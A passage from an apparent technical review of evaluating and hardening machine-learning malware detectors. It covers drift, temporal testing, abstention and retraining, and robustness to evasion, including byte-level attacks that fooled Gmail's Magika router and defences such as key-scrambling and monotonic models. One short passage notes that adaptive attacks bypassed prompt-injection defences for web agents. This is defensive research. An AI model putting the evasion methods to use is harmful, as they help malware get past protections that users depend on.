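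Thurner and colleagues acknowledge that they recorded perceptions and did not test the models. Their sample was mostly Western European and probably over-represented people interested in language models. The interviews ran from January 2025 to April 2026, so the earliest opinions are about models that are now far out of date. Practitioners' views on the consequences of an error should stay relevant longer than their views on the models' abilities.

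Banstola and colleagues ran a 14-month study in which two of them joined a university SOC as analysts and built an assistant that investigates an alert and drafts a report. Other analysts reused at least part of the draft text in 91% of 108 tickets from the study's last months, but reached the same verdict as the assistant in only 67% and kept its recommendation in 69%.

The assistant often disagreed with the analysts because it lacked base rates. It called 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as benign. Fifteen of the 26 came from one signature for a tunnelling service, which lets people reach a computer from outside the network. The alerts looked suspicious in isolation, but the analysts knew that students at this university often set up such tunnels. The assistant had no tool for looking this up. A table of how analysts had closed earlier alerts would probably have helped,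 but a better model might not have.

The analysts saw the assistant's draft before they decided, so their agreement with it isn't the same as accuracy. They also chose which tickets to give it, and it ran mostly on a fairly small model hosted in the SOC. The results therefore show how one team used an assistant, but they are weak evidence of how often the strongest current models err.

Analysts' own accounts also have limits. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, gave 12 analysts in a European SOC six cases built from that SOC's real alarms. The analysts correctly judged whether the alarm was true or false in 83% of their answers, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause. Neither experience nor confidence predicted who would explain well. The study covers one SOC and few cases, but it gives good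 reason not to treat an analyst's account of why a detector fails as a diagnosis. Interviews are better evidence of which errors cause problems, what people do about them and which local facts a detector lacks, while error rates have to be measured from logs and tests.

### A requirement that a developer can test

"High accuracy" is a poor requirement for a detector because a product that catches nothing can meet it. In the example of the thousand computers, the detector classifies 99.9% of new programs correctly, but a product that never raised an alert would classify 99.99% of them correctly.

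A usable requirement names the files it covers, the action, the highest acceptable error rate and the confidence with which the developer must demonstrate it. It also lists what the product must never block. For automatic quarantine on office computers, it might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Population | Programs new to the product, in the mix that customers' Windows office computers run |
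| Action | Quarantine without a person's approval |
| Maximum false-positive rate | 1 in 100,000 harmless programs |
| Confidence level | 95% |
| Never block | Windows system files; the medication software on a named list |
| Minimum detection | 80% of malicious programs, at the same threshold |

The last row is necessary because a detector that quarantines nothing would satisfy all the others. The maximum rate depends on how many wrongful quarantines the customer will tolerate. A thousand computers run about 100,000 new programs in 20 working days, so a rate of 1 in 100,000 means roughly one wrongful quarantine a month.

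The size of the test depends on the confidence level required. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, a test of *n* harmless programs would produce no false positives with probability 0.99999ⁿ. This falls below 5% at about 300,000 programs, so a developer who tests that many without a false positive can claim a rate of at most 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence. The 303,000 harmless files in the test set of Joyce and colleagues would be just enough. If the developer allows for one false positive, the test needs about 474,000 programs. The calculation assumes that each program is drawn independently and at random from the population, so including a thousand versions of the same installer would violate it.

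Testing a sample of files can't prove that a detector will never flag a protected one. The developer has to list the protected files and check every one of them against each new release, and the product needs a separate safeguard at run time in case the check misses something. The list should probably begin with legitimate software that behaves oddly. Some of the most prominent false positives that Saxe and Berlin found were antivirus installers and "dubious tools" that Invincea's own developers used. The product must also recognise protected files by something that attackers can't copy, such as an exact cryptographic fingerprint. Cylance's product trusted a video game without this protection, and researchers got malware past it by adding strings copied from the game.

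Finally, the requirement has to specify whether benign triggers count as false positives. For example, a company's own security scanner probes its network just as an intruder would, and retraining the detector to ignore such probes would hide real attacks at other companies. Instead, the customer has to tell the product which machine is the scanner. It makes sense to count these cases separately from the detector's other mistakes, because the vendor has to fix those.

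## Testing on past data, and what happens as the data change

Developers have to test whether a product meets a requirement such as "at most 1 wrongful quarantine per 100,000 harmless programs", and before release they can test it only on files that already exist. How well the result predicts next year's errors depends on how they chose those files and how quickly new files diverge from them.

### What a held-out test measures

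A held-out test counts a model's errors on labelled data that developers kept out of its training. The error rate is a fair estimate for future files if the test files and future files are independent draws from the same distribution. The quarantine example depends on this assumption too, so if customers start running different software, the claimed error rate can become false even though the detector has not changed.

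Many researchers use a variant called cross-validation. They split the data at random into, say, ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until each part has served once as the test set. This makes good use of scarce data. But malware comes in families of closely related programs, and a random split usually puts members of each family in both the training and test sets. The detector then only has to recognise relatives of malware it was trained on, whereas a released detector also has to recognise new families.

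Drift is the change over time in the data a deployed model receives, away from its training data. In *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) name three causes: attackers adapt, harmless software evolves, and some features stop being informative.

Most research on drift reports the F1 score, which combines precision with recall (another name for the true-positive rate):

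F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

A perfect detector has an F1 score of 1. F1 gives a false positive the same weight as a false negative, but the two rarely do a customer equal harm, so F1 is more useful for comparing detectors than for writing requirements.

### Ten pitfalls

Test results can also mislead for reasons other than time. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) describes ten common mistakes and suggests remedies.

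| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data do not represent what the detector will meet | Test on several estimates of the real mix; avoid combining incompatible sources |
| Label inaccuracy | Some labels are wrong or change later | Check a sample by hand; wait for labels to settle; keep uncertain cases in the test set |
| Data snooping | Training uses information that nobody would have in practice | Separate the test data early and respect dates |
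| Spurious correlations | The model relies on a side effect of how researchers collected the data | Use explanation tools to find the features behind the verdicts |
| Biased parameter selection | Developers tune the threshold or other settings on the test data | Tune on a separate validation set |
| Inappropriate baseline | Nobody compares the model with simpler methods | Include simple models and methods without learning |
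| Inappropriate performance measures | The chosen measure hides errors that matter in use | Pick measures that reflect daily operation |
| Base-rate fallacy | The interpretation ignores how rare attacks are | Relate false positives to the volume of harmless input |
| Lab-only evaluation | The test leaves out real conditions | Reproduce real timing, variety and computing limits, or deploy the system |
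| Inappropriate threat model | The test ignores attackers who target the model | Assume an attacker who studies the detector and adapts |

Arp and colleagues measured how common these mistakes are by reviewing 30 papers published over ten years at the four leading security conferences, with two reviewers per paper. Sampling bias was at least partly present in 90% of the papers and data snooping in 73%. Every paper had at least three of the pitfalls. The 30 papers were not a random sample, but the reviewers gave authors the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases. Of the 135 authors they contacted, 49 replied, and all 49 agreed that their own paper might suffer from at least one pitfall.

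Arp and colleagues also repeated published experiments to measure the damage. One used Drebin, a research detector for Android malware that uses features such as an app's permissions and the web addresses in its code. They combined 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play with 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese app stores, and Drebin caught 96.4% of the malicious ones. When they replaced the malware with 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play, Drebin caught 84.6%.

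The address play.google.com was one of the five strongest signs of a harmless app. Drebin had partly learned to tell app stores apart, and a test on the same mixture could not reveal this shortcut. The problem was also hard to see from accuracy, which fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%.

Another experiment shows why baselines matter. Kitsune, an intrusion detector built from neural networks, had done well on recorded traffic from an infection with Mirai, malware that takes over internet-connected devices. Arp and colleagues compared it with a rule that flags any ten-second window containing an unusual number of packets. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the rule caught 99.6% of the attack traffic and Kitsune caught 88.2%. The attack was so conspicuous that the test gave no reason to prefer a neural network, though Kitsune may be better at finding quieter attacks.

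### Testing in the order of time

Data snooping is especially easy to commit with dates, because a random split lets a model train on files from after the test period. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, set three constraints for a realistic test:

1. Every training file must be older than every test file.
2. Within each test period, harmless and malicious files must come from the same dates.
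3. The share of malware in the test data must be close to the share in real use.

The second constraint prevents another shortcut. If the harmless apps are newer than the malicious ones, a model can separate them by the version of Android's programming interface they use. The third constraint matters because precision depends on the base rate. This constraint applies only to test data, so developers may train on whatever mixture of harmless and malicious apps works best.

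Pendlebury and colleagues collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. In cross-validation, two research detectors, Drebin and MaMaDroid, had F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.83. When the researchers trained both on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the next two years, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32. The share of malware was the same in both tests, so the drop came from testing on apps newer than the training data. An unrealistic share of malware can hide such a drop completely. When 90% of the apps in the training and test data were malware, MaMaDroid scored 0.96 on the later apps.

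A single score for two years does not describe how a detector ages, so TESSERACT divides the test period into *N* slots, usually months, and measures performance in each. The area under time (AUT) then averages the curve through these points. With *f*(*k*) as the score in slot *k*, the formula is:

AUT = 1 / (*N* − 1) × Σ [*f*(*k*) + *f*(*k* + 1)] / 2, summed from *k* = 1 to *N* − 1

For monthly F1 scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, this gives (0.7 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.6. A detector that stays at 0.6 throughout has the same AUT, and so does one that climbs from 0.4 to 0.8. Developers therefore also need to look at the curve.

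Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) extended *TESSERACT* to 259,230 apps from five years and added AUT for shorter windows. Drebin, trained on apps from 2014, had an AUT of 0.72 in the first year after training, 0.51 in the second, and 0.39 in both the third and the fourth. In the original two-year test, the performance of a neural network that used Drebin's features declined more slowly than Drebin's, but over four years the two had nearly equal AUTs, at 0.49 and 0.50.

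These figures come from models that nobody updated, tested on a set of apps that was 10% malicious, so they do not predict how a maintained antivirus product will perform. Kan and colleagues also found less drift in Windows programs and PDF files than in Android apps. Joyce and colleagues tested their Windows detector for 12 weeks, which is too short to show how a detector ages over years.

### Lucky years and mismatched sources

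A test that meets all three constraints can still give misleading results. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) compared two Android datasets that both meet the constraints and cover 2014 to 2018. Drebin's average AUT for the year after training was 0.88 on one dataset and 0.72 on the other, and four other detectors also scored higher on the first.

Such differences are partly due to what Chow and colleagues call temporal luck. A developer who trains on one year and tests on the next may happen to pick a year in which little changed. The table shows Chow and colleagues' results for three detectors on the harder dataset. DeepDrebin is the neural network that uses Drebin's features, and MalScan analyses which parts of an app call each other.

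| Test year (training on the year before) | Drebin | DeepDrebin | MalScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| 2016 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| 2017 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 2018 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Mean | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Standard deviation | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

Someone who tested only on 2018 data would have ranked MalScan first, although it came last in the other three years. Chow and colleagues recommend repeating the test over successive periods and reporting the mean and standard deviation of the AUT. Four periods give only a rough idea of the spread, but they are far better than one.

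The rest of the explanation lies in how researchers assemble their data. Chow and colleagues examined four choices:

- **Dates.** An app's creation date is easy to forge, and old malware comes back into circulation. The date on which a store published the app is a better guide to what users met at the time. Windows has no central store that could supply such dates for most programs.
- **App stores.** HCC, usually the best of the five detectors, scored an F1 of 0.81 when its training and test apps came from Google Play, but 0.26 when the test apps came from other stores. With harmless apps from one source and malware from the other, it scored 0.94. When the researchers swapped the two sources in the test data, the score fell to 0.08.
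- **Labelling threshold.** Like Joyce and colleagues with Windows files, many researchers discard apps that only a few antivirus products flag. In AndroZoo, the collection from which most of these datasets come, a minimum of four detections removes more than 56% of all apps that at least one product flags. Lowering the minimum from 15 to 2 on one dataset cut HCC's AUT from 0.84 to 0.77.
- **Size.** None of the datasets they surveyed came with a stated reason for its size. By their own calculation, a representative sample of Google Play for 2021 to 2023 needs at least 196,450 apps.

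They recommend a minimum of two detections, which keeps more of the hard cases but still conflicts with Arp and colleagues' advice never to remove uncertain cases from test data. Pendlebury and colleagues also discarded uncertain apps. Nearly all the scores in this field therefore measure performance on files that antivirus products more or less agree about, and performance on disputed files is probably worse.

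Of 42 Android datasets in the literature, 40 violated at least three of the recommendations in *Beyond the TESSERACT*. That count depends on accepting the recommendations, some of which are new and open to dispute. But only 7 had been tested on more than one split in time, which is hard to defend under any standard.

Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, found careful studies of network intrusion detection that disagree about which algorithm is best. In one, random forests, which combine many decision trees, reached 99.9% accuracy and two kinds of neural network reached 98%, while in other studies neural networks did best. Le argues that differences in test design best explain the disagreement, because they can change results by more than the gaps between algorithms. A vendor choosing an algorithm should therefore compare the candidates on its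 own recent data before relying on a published ranking.

### Handing over doubtful cases

A detector can leave doubtful files unclassified and pass them to a person or a slower analysis. This is called abstention, or classification with rejection. Microsoft's antivirus does something similar when it holds back a suspicious file until larger models in the cloud have examined it.

A model that has to choose between "harmless" and "malicious" can give an extreme score to a file unlike anything in its training data. Looking for doubtful files only among scores near the threshold would miss such a file.

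Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending TRANSCEND*, present a method called Transcendent that checks how well a file fits the class the model has chosen for it. It works in four steps:

1. Before release, developers set aside labelled files for calibration and compute a nonconformity score for each, which measures how poorly the file fits its class.
2. When a new file arrives, the model picks a class, and Transcendent computes the file's nonconformity score for that class.
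3. Transcendent then calculates the file's credibility, which is the share of calibration files in that class that fit no better than the new file.
4. If the credibility is below the threshold for that class, Transcendent rejects the verdict and quarantines the file for expert analysis.

Suppose the model classifies a file as harmless, and only 20 of 1,000 harmless calibration files fit the class as poorly as this one. The file's credibility is 2%, so a threshold of 5% would reject the verdict. Each class has its own threshold, and the developers choose both before release using labelled data. The published experiments used the thresholds that gave the highest F1 on the accepted files while rejecting less than 15% of all files.

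Rejecting files creates work, because someone must examine them. Pendlebury and colleagues tested an earlier rejection method on two years of apps. The method raised Drebin's AUT on the accepted apps from 0.58 to 0.72, but it rejected 10,283 apps, or about 430 a month. For MaMaDroid, it rejected 3,595 apps and lowered the AUT from 0.32 to 0.28.

### Confidence under drift

Abstention helps only if a detector is less confident when it is wrong, and drift can weaken that connection. Herzog and colleagues tested this connection with ten Android detectors and four versions of Transcendent. Two of the detectors each had two alternative confidence scores, so there were sixteen combinations in total. The apps came from Hypercube, a dataset that follows the recommendations of Chow and colleagues, and the results cover 30 months up to December 2024.

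The detectors received 400 new labels a month for retraining. In a separate simulation, the researchers set a rejection threshold at the start of each month so that it would have rejected an average of 400 apps a month over the previous six months.

Across the sixteen combinations, the 400 least confident verdicts contained 17% to 31% of a month's errors, compared with about 12% for 400 apps picked at random. An analyst who reviewed those 400 verdicts would therefore have missed more than two thirds of the errors. Some detectors were wrong more often than usual on their most confident verdicts. CADE, which measures how far an app lies from the centre of each class, had an error rate of 17% on the most confident 1% of its verdicts, about twice its overall rate.

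Abstention lowered F1 on the accepted apps in nine of the sixteen combinations. The choice of confidence score could determine whether F1 rose or fell, even when the verdicts were identical. HCC's F1 fell by 13 percentage points with one score and rose by 4 with another. F1 rose by between 6 and 7 points for all four versions of Transcendent.

Abstention can lower F1 on the accepted apps and still improve the system as a whole. Suppose a detector makes 60 correct detections, 40 false positives and 40 false negatives, for an F1 of 0.60. Now suppose it abstains on 20 of the correct detections, 5 of the false positives and 5 of the false negatives, and passes those apps to an analyst. F1 on the remaining apps falls to 0.53, but if the analyst judges all 30 correctly, the combined F1 is 0.65. Herzog and colleagues did not simulate analysts' verdicts, so their results show how reliable the unreviewed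 verdicts are, but not how well a company with enough analysts would do.

The workload was hard to control too. The analysts' promised workload of 400 apps a month averaged 11.7% of arrivals. Thirteen combinations rejected somewhat less than that, but one version of CADE rejected 23.6%, about twice that share. A product needs a rule for months when it rejects more files than analysts can review. It could raise an alert and let the file run, or hold the file until an analyst is free. The right choice depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

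Herzog and colleagues studied only Android malware and mostly used one set of features, so their exact figures may not apply to other products. But developers of other products can use the same test. A developer who plans to rely on abstention should measure, for each month after the training period, what share of all errors fall among the rejected cases.

### Monitoring after release

A released detector produces scores immediately, but the labels that would show whether its verdicts were right arrive later or never. Monitoring therefore has to combine quick signals that don't need labels with slower measurements that do.

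The quick signals include the distribution of scores, the share of files the detector flags, and the share it rejects. Researchers have also built dedicated drift detectors. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) describes one by Mishra and Stamp that groups files by similarity and needs no labels. Such signals show that the data have changed, but the change may be harmless, such as a new release of a popular program. The signals can also be falsely reassuring. In the tests on Hypercube, most of the detectors rejected fewer apps than planned, and the shortfall usually grew over the same months that their F1 scores fell.

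Labels take time because antivirus vendors don't recognise new malware immediately. *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2015) cites a study in which antivirus products detected 66% of malware within a day and 93% within a month. Labels from VirusTotal settle after about a year. A team can therefore publish a provisional error rate soon after release, but should recalculate it once the labels have settled. To do this, the team must keep the old verdicts and the files or their fingerprints.

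The delay also affects tests before release. Miller and colleagues evaluated a detector on 1.1 million programs submitted to VirusTotal over two and a half years, retraining it every week. With the labels available at each retraining, it caught 72% of malware at a false-positive rate of 0.5%. With labels from months later, it appeared to catch 91%. The training files were older than the test files in both cases, so checking the first constraint of TESSERACT would not have revealed the error. Training labels also need to predate the test period.

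The choice of files to label also matters. Analysts usually examine alerts and doubtful cases, so they learn little about the files a detector passed with confidence. Random checks avoid this bias but can be very inefficient. In the earlier example of office computers, 1 new program in 10,000 was malicious and the detector missed 5% of those, or 5 programs in every million. Experts who checked 80 randomly chosen programs each working day would find a missed program about once every ten years.

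Random checks of alerts are much more practical, because false positives are common among them. To estimate false negatives, a vendor can rescan previously passed files with newer signatures and investigate infections that customers report. Neither method finds malware that nobody ever recognises, so the estimate is a lower bound.

### When retraining helps

Retraining helps when new labelled files contain patterns that the old ones lacked, such as those of a new malware family. Pendlebury and colleagues measured how much labelling this takes. Each month they labelled the apps whose classifications were least certain and added them to the training data. The table shows the resulting AUT over two years.

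| Share of new apps labelled | Labels needed | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 1% | 709 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 5% | 3,589 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 25% | 17,989 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| All | 71,988 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

For Drebin, about 30 labels a month gave more than half of the possible improvement, and labelling all the data was no better than labelling a quarter of it.

Miller and colleagues also found that ten expert reviews a day raised detection from 72% to 77%, and 80 a day raised it to 89%. They simulated the experts' answers using antivirus verdicts from at least eight months later, which assumes that experts are nearly always right. When the simulated reviewers instead recognised 90% of malware and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless files, detection was still 82%.

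Miller and colleagues' system mainly sent reviewers files that neither the antivirus scanners nor the current model had identified as malware. This raised detection by 17 percentage points more than reviewing the most uncertain files did. Reviewing uncertain files was a good choice for Pendlebury and colleagues, but Miller and colleagues already had rough antivirus labels for every file, so reviews were probably most useful where those labels were likely to be wrong. Letting a model supply all its own labels is not a workable substitute for experts. Miller and colleagues cite an earlier detector of malicious JavaScript for which this approach proved infeasible.

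Regular retraining does not always stop the decline. On Hypercube, every detector lost between 0.8 and 1.6 points of F1 a month despite its 400 new labels. On three older datasets, performance mostly stayed stable or improved. One possible reason for the difference is that Hypercube counts an app as malicious if it has at least two detections, and so includes difficult cases that older datasets often left out.

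A developer can check whether retraining helps by training one model with the newest data and one without it, then testing both on the following month's data. If the newer model is no better, the features may no longer separate malware from harmless files, and the remedy is to change the features or add another kind of analysis. If the newer model is better on average, it may still misclassify some files that the old model classified correctly, so a better average alone does not justify a release.

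## Testing against an attacker and designing for robustness

An attacker who has studied a detector can evade it by changing malicious files in ways that lower their scores, whereas drift happens even without such an attacker. Good results on past files are therefore weak evidence that the detector resists evasion. Developers need to test for evasion separately, and sometimes they need a different kind of model.

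### What the attacker knows, changes and tries

A threat model describes the attackers a product should withstand. For evasion, it includes what they know about the detector, how they can change a file, and how many files they can submit to see its verdicts.

A white-box attacker has the model, including all its parameters. According to Nasr and colleagues, a black-box attacker, who lacks the model, can either query the product and adjust the file after each verdict or use a transfer attack. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute model on similar data, finds changes that fool it, and hopes they also fool the real model.

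Vendors have some control over how attackers test malware against their products. Microsoft writes that attackers traditionally tested new versions offline against antivirus products until one evaded detection. When the models run on Microsoft's servers, attackers must either skip this test or run it where Microsoft can see it.

Deciding which changes to allow an attacker is harder. Researchers in image recognition usually limit attackers to changes too small for a person to notice. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, point out that this limit makes no sense for malware, because the victim never looks at the file's bytes. The modified program only has to keep working. Removing part of a program may break it, while adding content usually doesn't, so many threat models allow additions of any size but no removals.

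A detector's evasion rate means little without the threat model. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) let attackers add up to 100 pieces of harmless code to Android malware that a detector had caught. Against DeepDrebin, an ordinary neural network, random additions hid about half of the malware, while an attacker who had the model hid all of it.

### Letting the attacker adapt

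An adaptive attacker knows the defence and optimises the attack against it. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) takes this definition from earlier work by Carlini and colleagues, along with the rule that testing a defence only on older attacks establishes nothing. The rule is strict but sensible. Old attacks can expose a weak defence, but a defence that withstands them may have blocked only those particular attacks.

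*Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) reports tests of detectors for malicious PDFs. After training on files from one attack, the detectors resisted that attack well, but most failed every time against a second one. Versions retrained with a focus on conserved features, which the malware needs to work, resisted the second attack completely. But relying on these features does not guarantee robustness, since a third attack fairly often defeated a detector that used no others.

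Defences for language models have a similar record. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites one study that bypassed 12 defences and another that bypassed all eight it tested. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) concludes that withstanding a fixed set of attacks is not enough to consider a defence robust.

A test can also be too weak to show whether a defense works. In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) ran malware through a tool that rewrites a program's code without changing what it does. Their protected detector caught 99.86% of the rewritten files, but the unprotected one caught 99.80%, so the rewriting was a very weak attack. A clear gap appeared only when they also added random noise to the extracted features. The protected detector had trained on the same kind of noise, and the experiment does not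 show that a working program could have such features.

For a test to be useful, the testers therefore need to know the design of the defence and have enough time to adapt their attacks to it. They should check that the modified malware still works and report success rates for several amounts of change, since a defence that withstands five changed bytes can fail at ten.

### The Gmail file router

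Nasr and colleagues tested Magika against an attacker. Magika is the machine-learning component that helps Gmail choose a specialised scanner for each attachment that passes the signature check. Its developers stated that they had not designed it to resist attackers.

The public version of Magika had the same parameters as the one in Gmail, so anyone could mount a white-box attack. Magika also reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, regardless of size.

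Researchers tested Magika on 1,130 files, ten for each of the 113 file types it recognised. Changing five bytes was enough to make Magika misclassify 90% of the files, but the researchers did not require the changed files to still open. For seven common formats, including PDF, Word and ZIP, they then changed only bytes that don't affect how the file works. Magika misclassified 90% of these files after 13 bytes were changed, and all of them after further changes.

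With Google's permission, the researchers also sent a malicious PDF through Gmail to their own account, and Gmail delivered it. They had picked a PDF that popular antivirus scanners missed, and they had to get it past Gmail's other file-type checks in a way that might stop some recipients from opening it. This one delivery shows that an attacker could evade the whole system, but not how often that would work.

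The researchers then looked for a defence against transfer attacks, assuming that Gmail would switch to a private model. The attacker in these tests knew each defence method and could train substitute models, but did not know the private parameters or secrets.

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Retrain the private model from a different random start | With 10 changed bytes, success fell from 90% to 35%. With many substitute models, it approached that of a direct attack. |
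| Use a different network architecture | Success fell, then rose again as the attacker trained more varied substitutes. |
| Read different parts of the file, at secret positions | Success fell sharply, but exceeded 90% when the attacker trained enough substitutes. |
| Adjust the public model so that it reacts to changes differently from the private one | Attacks with no extra substitutes became less effective. Extra substitutes restored much of their effect. |
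| Adversarial training | The model resisted small changes. Success neared 100% once the attacker changed more bytes than the training had covered. |
| Scramble the input with a secret key | Success was 20% at 50 changed bytes, even with 512 substitutes. |

In adversarial training, developers add files modified by an attack, with their correct labels, to the training data. This lowered Magika's accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97% when the training covered changes of up to 10 bytes, and to below 90% when it covered changes of up to 15 bytes. Nasr and colleagues rejected the method because even a small drop in accuracy affects millions of Gmail users.

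Adversarial training has worked better elsewhere. In Gimenez and colleagues' tests on Windows malware, it stopped about 95% of attacks without reducing detection. *REPLICANT* (2026) reports that it also protected malware detectors against an attack not used in training. Two versions of the training lowered F1 in the first month by an average of 3.1 and 5.6 points, but four of the seven detectors performed better over the whole test period. According to *The Attacker Moves Second*, developers must compute new attacks as the model changes during training, because training on a fixed set of attacks quickly fails. Even then, adversarial training protects only against the kinds of attack it covered.

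Google put the last defence in the table into production. It scrambles the bytes with one round of AES, a standard cipher that normally uses at least ten. One round leaves enough of the pattern for Gmail's model to learn from, while more rounds reduced accuracy considerably. Changes that fool a substitute model trained with another key rarely fool Gmail's model. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file. If the key leaked, Google would presumably have to train a new model, since the current one learned from bytes scrambled with that key.

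The researchers acknowledge several limits. The defence addresses transfer attacks, so an attacker who has the private model and key, or who can make many queries, could still succeed. Changing many bytes, even at random, causes some misrouting. The number of changed bytes is only a rough measure of effort, because attackers can change more. The researchers did not confirm that the malware still worked after the changes, except for the files in their demonstration.

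### Detectors that additions cannot fool

An attacker cannot evade a monotonic classifier by adding content to a file, because added content can never lower the file's score. Suppose a detector uses two features. Feature *a* is 1 if the program can encrypt many files at once and 0 otherwise, and *b* is the number of functions it contains that are typical of harmless software. An ordinary model might learn the score 4*a* − *b* and flag anything above 2. A monotonic model cannot give any feature a negative weight, so it has to ignore *b*.

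| Program | *a* | *b* | Ordinary score, 4*a* − *b* | Monotonic score, 4*a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | 1 | 1 | 3 (flagged) | 4 (flagged) |
| The same ransomware with three harmless functions added | 1 | 4 | 0 (passed) | 4 (flagged) |
| Legitimate backup program | 1 | 5 | −1 (passed) | 4 (flagged) |

The monotonic model's drawback is that it cannot use evidence of harmlessness, so it flags the backup program in the last row. Raising the threshold to avoid this would also let the ransomware through.

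Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, compared a monotonic malware detector with an unrestricted one on more than a million programs. The monotonic detector caught 62% of malware at a 1% false-positive rate, a drop of about 13% that they called the "cost of security".

Microsoft deployed its first monotonic models in late 2018 and had three in use by 2019. They detect less malware than ordinary models, so Microsoft runs both. On an average of 200,000 devices a month, one of the monotonic models blocked malware that the other models missed. Such a model can catch, for example, malware signed with fraudulently obtained certificates, which attackers often use, because it does not count a signature as evidence that a file is safe. Microsoft also said that these models were key to preventing the kind of bypass that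 worked on Cylance.

However, Microsoft uses another model to combine the outputs of all its classifiers. The guarantee covers the monotonic model's own score, and it extends to the final verdict only if the combining step is also monotonic. A simple way to ensure this is to block every file the monotonic model flags, but then the product also blocks all of that model's false positives.

Recent work has reduced the cost. Herzog and colleagues explain that an ordinary neural network adds up the contributions of all the features, so harmless ones can cancel malicious ones. Their detector, MalSets, takes the maximum instead. A small network turns each feature of an app, such as a permission or a web address, into a list of 200 numbers. For each position *j* in the list, MalSets keeps only the highest value found in the app, *r*ⱼ. The score is a weighted sum of these maxima plus a constant *c*,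 with no negative weights:

score = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*₂₀₀*r*₂₀₀ + *c*, with every *w*ⱼ ≥ 0

Adding a feature cannot lower a maximum, so it cannot lower the score. The table compares F1 for ordinary and monotonic versions of four detectors over 30 months without attacks.

| Detector | Ordinary F1 | Monotonic F1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin (linear model) | 0.31 | 0.24 | 23% |
| LightGBM (decision trees) | 0.38 | 0.24 | 37% |
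| DeepDrebin (neural network) | 0.38 | 0.13 | 65% |
| MalSets design | 0.48 | 0.38 | 20% |

None of the five attacks in the study got past any monotonic version. Herzog and colleagues also let the attacker modify every malicious app, with monthly retraining on the modified apps. F1 for the ordinary version of MalSets then fell from 0.48 to 0.37, or to 0.30 if the attacker also kept the apps out of the analysts' monthly review. The monotonic version stayed at 0.38. The ordinary version is therefore better when few attackers target it but worse when they all do. Herzog and colleagues did not test intermediate levels of attack, which most products probably face.

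### Removing and disguising features

Monotonic models don't stop attackers who remove malicious features or hide them, for example by compressing the program so its contents can't be read until it runs. Herzog and colleagues consider these changes feasible but didn't test them.

Adding content to a file can lower some of its feature values. For example, many detectors use the share of each byte value among a file's readable strings, and adding new strings lowers the shares of the bytes they don't contain. An attacker can therefore sometimes evade a model by adding content, even if the model is monotonic in its features. Gimenez and colleagues tested this with eight attacks on 200 malicious Windows programs. On standard features, a monotonic neural network resisted in 71.5% of cases, compared with 82.0% for an ordinary network.

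They then chose 40 features that are hard to reduce without the malware's source code, such as the number of imported functions. With these features, the monotonic network resisted every attack but detected malware poorly. It scored a random malicious file above a random harmless one 69% of the time, compared with 92% for the ordinary network on standard features. An ordinary random forest on the same 40 features reached 95% and resisted attacks 98.5% of the time, so most of the benefit came from the choice of features.

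Developers can sometimes make features harder to manipulate by combining them. If an attacker swaps one Windows function for another that does the same job, the count of the first falls, but the combined count of both stays the same. Gimenez and colleagues built a detector that learns such combinations from examples of attacks. It resisted attacks 96% of the time with a detection score of 93%, but it isn't guaranteed to resist substitutions missing from its examples.

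The approach also extends to running programs. The model in *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* scores a program from a log of its actions. New log entries can only raise the estimated probability that the program is malicious, so a program can't lower its score by performing harmless actions.

### What a certificate covers

A robustness certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no attacker within stated limits can change a verdict. Gimenez and colleagues define these limits as a list of permitted kinds of change. If none of these changes can lower any feature, and the model is monotonic, a file that the detector flags stays flagged however often the attacker applies them. The guarantee fails if attackers find a kind of change that isn't on the list.

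Most other certified malware detectors guarantee their verdict only against a limited amount of change, and they rely on voting. One method splits a file into chunks and classifies each chunk separately. If *m* chunks vote "malicious" and *h* vote "harmless", an attacker who alters *k* chunks can switch at most *k* votes. The verdict stays "malicious" as long as *m* − *k* > *h* + *k*, or *k* < (*m* − *h*)/2. With 15 votes against 5, the attacker can alter any four chunks without changing the result. This calculation assumes a fixed number of chunks, so it does not hold if the attacker can add unlimited content.

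Another method, randomized smoothing, classifies many randomly altered copies of the file and takes the majority verdict. Giri and colleagues apply it to a list of 2,381 features. In their worked example, 90 of 100 copies are classified as malicious, so they calculate that the true share is very likely at least 78%. From this they derive a radius of about 0.23 around the original list of features, and claim that the verdict holds for any list within it.

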